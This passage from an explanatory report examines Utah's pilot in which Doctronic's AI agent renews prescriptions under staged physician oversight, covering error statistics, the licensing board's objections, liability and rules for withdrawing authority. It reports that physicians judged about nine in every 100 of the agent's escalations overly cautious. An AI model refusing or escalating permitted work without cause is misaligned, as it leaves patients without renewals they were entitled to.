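Such a trial would still be too small to measure harm to patients, as Penda's experience with 9,691 patients suggests. It would also be too short to detect a loss of skill among staff, or the change in their workload when an agent takes the easy cases and leaves them the hard ones. To detect these effects, hospitals need to keep measuring after the trial ends and keep sending a few requests through the old process for comparison.

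## Extending or withdrawing an agent's authority: prescription renewals in Utah

A hospital that has measured how well its agent works can decide whether to give it more authority or less. Most organisations make this decision in private, but the US state of Utah has had to make it in public. Since January 2026, the state has let an AI agent from the start-up Doctronic handle renewals of about 190 prescription drugs, under an agreement that sets out how the agent can be given more independence.

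### Four stages of authority

An agent usually gains authority in four stages. In the first, silent running, the agent decides how it would handle real requests but takes no action. Staff handle the same requests as usual without seeing its decisions, and someone later compares the two. In the second stage, people approve each action before the agent takes it. In the third, the agent acts alone and people review every action afterwards. In the fourth, they review only a sample.

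| Stage | What should allow the next stage | What should lead to a step back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Experts who don't know which decisions were the agent's find its serious errors no more common than those of staff | Nothing, since the agent has no authority yet |
| Approval of every action | Enough cases of each kind without a serious error, and evidence that approvers catch planted errors | Signs that approvers no longer read what they approve |
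| After-the-fact review of every action | A low error rate in a larger number of cases, with each error found in time to repair it | A serious error, or reviews that come too late to prevent harm |
| Sampled review | No further stage | A rising error rate, or a change in the agent, its tasks or the people it serves |

Silent running is the only stage in which staff decide without knowing the agent's answer, though it is easy to skip because it saves no work. Once staff see the answer, some of their agreement may come from following it, as physicians did in the trials with deliberately flawed advice.

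The largest step is from approval to after-the-fact review (A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale), because errors can then reach patients before anyone reviews the renewals.

Utah's agreement starts with a person approving the agent's renewals. To show that its agent was ready, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The agent's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. These results are encouraging, but to renew a prescription the agent has to make a different judgment, about whether a drug chosen months ago still suits the patient.

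### How the agent handles a renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The office can temporarily set aside state rules so that companies can test AI, and here it let software renew prescriptions, which the law reserves for licensed professionals.

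The patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician.

Next, the agent asks the patient about:

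- the exact drug, the dose, and how and when they take it
- the condition it treats, and whether it is working
- side effects and other symptoms
- other medicines and supplements
- allergies
- recent changes in their health, and whether they have had the recommended laboratory tests

The agent compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Suppose a patient on blood pressure tablets reports feeling dizzy when standing up. The dose may now be too high, so the agent should hand the case to a physician.

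It must also escalate when the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, the drug may be causing complications, or the complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't specify. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

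### The three phases

Published accounts of the pilot's phases conflict. Under the original agreement, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement requires review of every case in the second phase and allows sampling only in the third, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second.

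According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions. The office changed the rule so that each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

The new rule is much better. Without it, blood thinners could have reached the second phase based on reviews of allergy tablets, because 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs average 1.3 per drug. But the new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many people immediately return to renew a second or third drug. Someone taking three blood pressure drugs could therefore count three times, although all three renewals are based on much the same account of their health.

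The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds. Without them, the company and the state can decide what is good enough after seeing the results. Utah did set thresholds for Legion Health, which is in a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate at which physicians agree with Legion's AI must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000.

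### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed every case. Fierce Healthcare reports the percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 cases:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| **The AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| The first physician agreed | 66 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 4 |
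| Neither physician agreed | 2 |
| **The AI escalated the case** | **28** |
| The physician agreed | 19 |
| The physician called it overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is generous because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

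We can estimate the results if a second physician had reviewed every case. The second physician overruled the first in about 6% of the recommended renewals. If the two were equally strict, the second would also have objected to about another 6%, which the first had approved. Both would then have approved about 85% of the renewals and agreed with each other on about 88%. That fits the statement in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

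So the AI seems to judge these cases much as Doctronic's physicians do. But the physicians work for the company that wants the pilot to advance, and they may have been inclined to accept a recommendation they had already seen.

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% pass mark. But if good physicians agree with each other only 88% of the time, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 98% when reviewers judge independently. A mark that high could reward reviewers who defer to the AI. A limit on serious errors, judged by outside physicians, would be a better test.

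An agent can also pass a small trial by luck. With 250 requests, a threshold of "more than 98%" agreement allows at most four disagreements. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight.

### 2,317 requests, fewer than 600 completed

Later figures look much worse. On October 22, the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to the summary of the data in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter.

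The two sets of figures probably count different things. The 72% seems to cover cases where the AI gathered enough information to make a recommendation. Many of the 2,317 requests may have ended earlier because the drug wasn't on the list, the software couldn't read the photo or the patient gave up. If the 600 renewals were also 72% of the cases the AI assessed, it assessed at most about 830, and nearly 1,500 requests ended before assessment. The AI may also have become more cautious after May, or "completed" may have a narrower meaning.

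The 72% figure is more useful for judging the AI's decisions, and the one-quarter figure is more useful for judging how much the service helps patients. To interpret the second figure, the state would need to know what happened to everyone else. A patient who gave up and called their doctor lost a few minutes, but one who stopped taking the drug may be in danger.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the physicians reviewed all of the roughly 600 completed renewals, the rate is just over 2%. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, and in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the pharmacy would receive such renewals before any physician had reviewed them.

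The pilot was still in phase one in August. It had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two groups of drugs could have reached 250 renewals each. Most of the list must therefore still have needed prior approval. The agreement's first year ended in October, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients.

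The independent review was slow to start. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for one. The state had begun a third-party evaluation by August. In November, Nonalgorithmic reported that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's figures, with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Volunteers from outside the company are a clear improvement, but unless they can see the patients' medical records, they will miss anything the AI failed to find out about those patients.

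Utah has meanwhile expanded its programme with new pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. In the acne pilot, an AI system can diagnose a condition and start a treatment, so it could make kinds of errors that a renewal service can't.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error may not have occurred yet. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We can ask how high *p* could be before a clean record became unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately

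***p* = 3 / *n*.**

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | The true rate could still be as high as | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true error rate could be far below these upper limits, but even the 1,000 cases in Utah's second phase can't rule out a rate that would harm many people if the service spread nationwide.

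The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the limits rise to 2% for 250 cases and 0.5% for 1,000.

It also gives only an average across cases. If one renewal in 50 is for a blood thinner, 1,000 clean cases include about 20 blood thinner renewals, and the error rate for those could still be as high as 14%. Requiring 250 cases from each group reduces this problem, but a single group can still contain both safe and risky drugs.

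Sampled review would add evidence very slowly at the pilot's present size. The AI completed fewer than 70 renewals a month, so a 5% to 10% sample would include only about three to seven cases each month. The state should set a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

### Why agreement isn't safety

When physicians approved a renewal, they judged it on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban has developed a stomach ulcer and doesn't mention it. The AI recommends renewal, the physician agrees, and the case counts as a success, even though the patient could then bleed internally.

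Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, warned about the danger of blood thinners in an interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed, and said, "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now."

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the AI's information is limited. A full medical record can contain facts that Surescripts may not, such as kidney tests, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in pharmacy data. The agent can ask about these things, but patients may not know or remember. Four researchers, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

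The memorandum also describes the drug list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and Nonalgorithmic points out that patients need blood tests to use it safely.

The absence of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety. Doctronic has to report adverse outcomes only if it becomes aware of them, and a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company. To measure safety, the state would have to follow patients through hospital and pharmacy records, perhaps for 90 days after each renewal, and compare them with similar patients whose own doctors renewed their drugs. Doctors also renew drugs they shouldn't, so the state would need that comparison to tell whether the agent is more or less dangerous than they are.

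### The call for suspension

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had already told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

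The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, a physician still approved every renewal, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, provided that physicians review each case properly, but a poor one to the board's deeper objection, because the pilot is meant to reach a point where physicians no longer approve each renewal. The board would have had a stronger case if it had asked the state to stay in phase one until outsiders had checked the results. Physicians would still have approved each renewal, protecting patients while the pilot continued to produce evidence.

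The criticism changed the pilot. The state set up a working group with the board, and in May it considered three ways to deal with the missing records: requiring access to a patient's records or a free video visit, encouraging patients to accept one of these, or changing nothing. It recommended encouraging patients, with Doctronic recording why they decline.

Its main argument was that many ordinary renewals are based on no better information. Doctors covering for colleagues approve long queues of refill requests with little review. Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. But an emergency refill covers a gap, whereas Doctronic's service can replace several visits in a row. The memorandum concedes that long-term records matter most for chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. The carelessness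 of other renewals is also a better reason to improve them than to add another careless route.

The office also proposed stricter rules for the riskier drugs. Before each refill of a blood thinner, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery, and refer any "yes" to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, have recent laboratory results on file and see a physician after about 90 days. The office also wanted to remove the heart rhythm drug flecainide from the list, and has since removed both it and the headache drug butalbital.

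### Who oversees the agent and who answers for it

Stanford Law School calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful, but finds too little evidence from before the launch and no clear account of who is responsible for errors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Utah's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in the subtitle of an article for *Health Affairs Forefront*. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards similar to those for doctors.

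Responsibility is particularly unclear for the physician named on the prescription. The state requires a physician's name on every renewal, but the agreement exempts that physician from professional discipline if they only lend their name to the AI's renewals and have no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it also means the patient can learn very little from the name about who made the decision.

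Patients keep the right to sue Doctronic, but according to the memorandum, the company's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted Doctronic to remove the denial of liability and not apply the cap to renewals. The office now states in its FAQ that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry insurance against harm from AI.

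Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That leaves the decision about each phase largely to the state office that approved the company's proposal.

### The case for access

The best reason to take these risks is that people are also harmed when they run out of medicine. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and by one estimate in the memorandum, 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. A new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic charges $4 and can renew a prescription in minutes at any time of day.

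The state and the company cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Most of those deaths have little to do with renewals, since people also stop because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including cost, and faster renewals would solve only some of those difficulties.

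Nobody has yet shown that the pilot reduces missed doses. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most of them in later phases. The office had heard praise for the service's 24-hour availability and support for several languages.

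People without a regular doctor could gain the most from AI renewals, but they are also the least likely to have recent records that would reveal a problem. Without an AI renewal, they may get no drug at all, so some extra risk could be worthwhile. Patients who have a doctor gain only convenience and may lose a check-up, because, as Stanford Law School notes, physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in. It would make sense to offer patients without a doctor a free video visit and to notify the other patients' doctors of each renewal. The state could then measure whether patients miss fewer doses and still have check-ups.

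### When to step back

Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. But the agreement doesn't describe how to move from a later phase to an earlier one. Cancelling a service that thousands of people may one day use is a drastic step, and officials could easily put it off. Smaller steps that everyone has agreed on in advance would be easier to take:

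| What happens | A proportionate response |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model or its settings | Test the new version silently on past requests, then require approval for the kinds of cases it decides differently |
| The company adds a drug | Require approval for that drug until it has its own record |
| The service reaches new patients, such as those in another state | Require approval for those patients at first |
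| A renewal causes serious harm | Return that drug to approval at once and search past renewals for the same fault |
| Physicians disagree more often, or escalations fall without explanation | Review every case until someone finds the cause |
| Reviews fall behind | Stop unapproved renewals until reviewers catch up |

A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, has called the system overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. In the first five months, reviewers called nine in every 100 cases overly cautious escalations and agreed with another 19 escalations. Suppose the retuned system approves all nine but also three of the 19. It would approve 84 cases instead of 72, and the approvals that neither physician supported would rise from about two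 to five, or from 3% to 6% of all approvals. Reviewers couldn't have seen this increase earlier, because the old system never approved those cases.

Testing a new version on past requests is also limited, because it might ask different questions and the saved conversations contain only the answers to the old ones. The company would still need a period of approval with live patients.

The drug list is also likely to change. Doctronic left out all injected drugs for safety, but Pavelle hopes to add some for diabetes and weight loss once the system has a proven record. A good record with blood pressure tablets would be little evidence that the system can handle injected drugs safely.

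One serious error in 1,000 cases, instead of none, raises the highest plausible rate of serious errors from 0.3% to about 0.5%. The cause of the error matters more than this increase. An error that occurred because a patient lied about an ulcer may be rare and hard to prevent. But if the software misread a dose on a common label, it may already have made the same mistake many times, and the state shouldn't wait for a second case before requiring human approval again.

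Returning to physician approval also requires enough physicians to review the renewals. If Doctronic dismissed most of its reviewers after reaching the third phase, patients would run out of tablets while waiting for approval. The state should therefore require the company to keep enough physicians available and maintain a list of patients whose supply will end soon. Pharmacists could cover some of the gap with emergency refills, but usually for only about a month.
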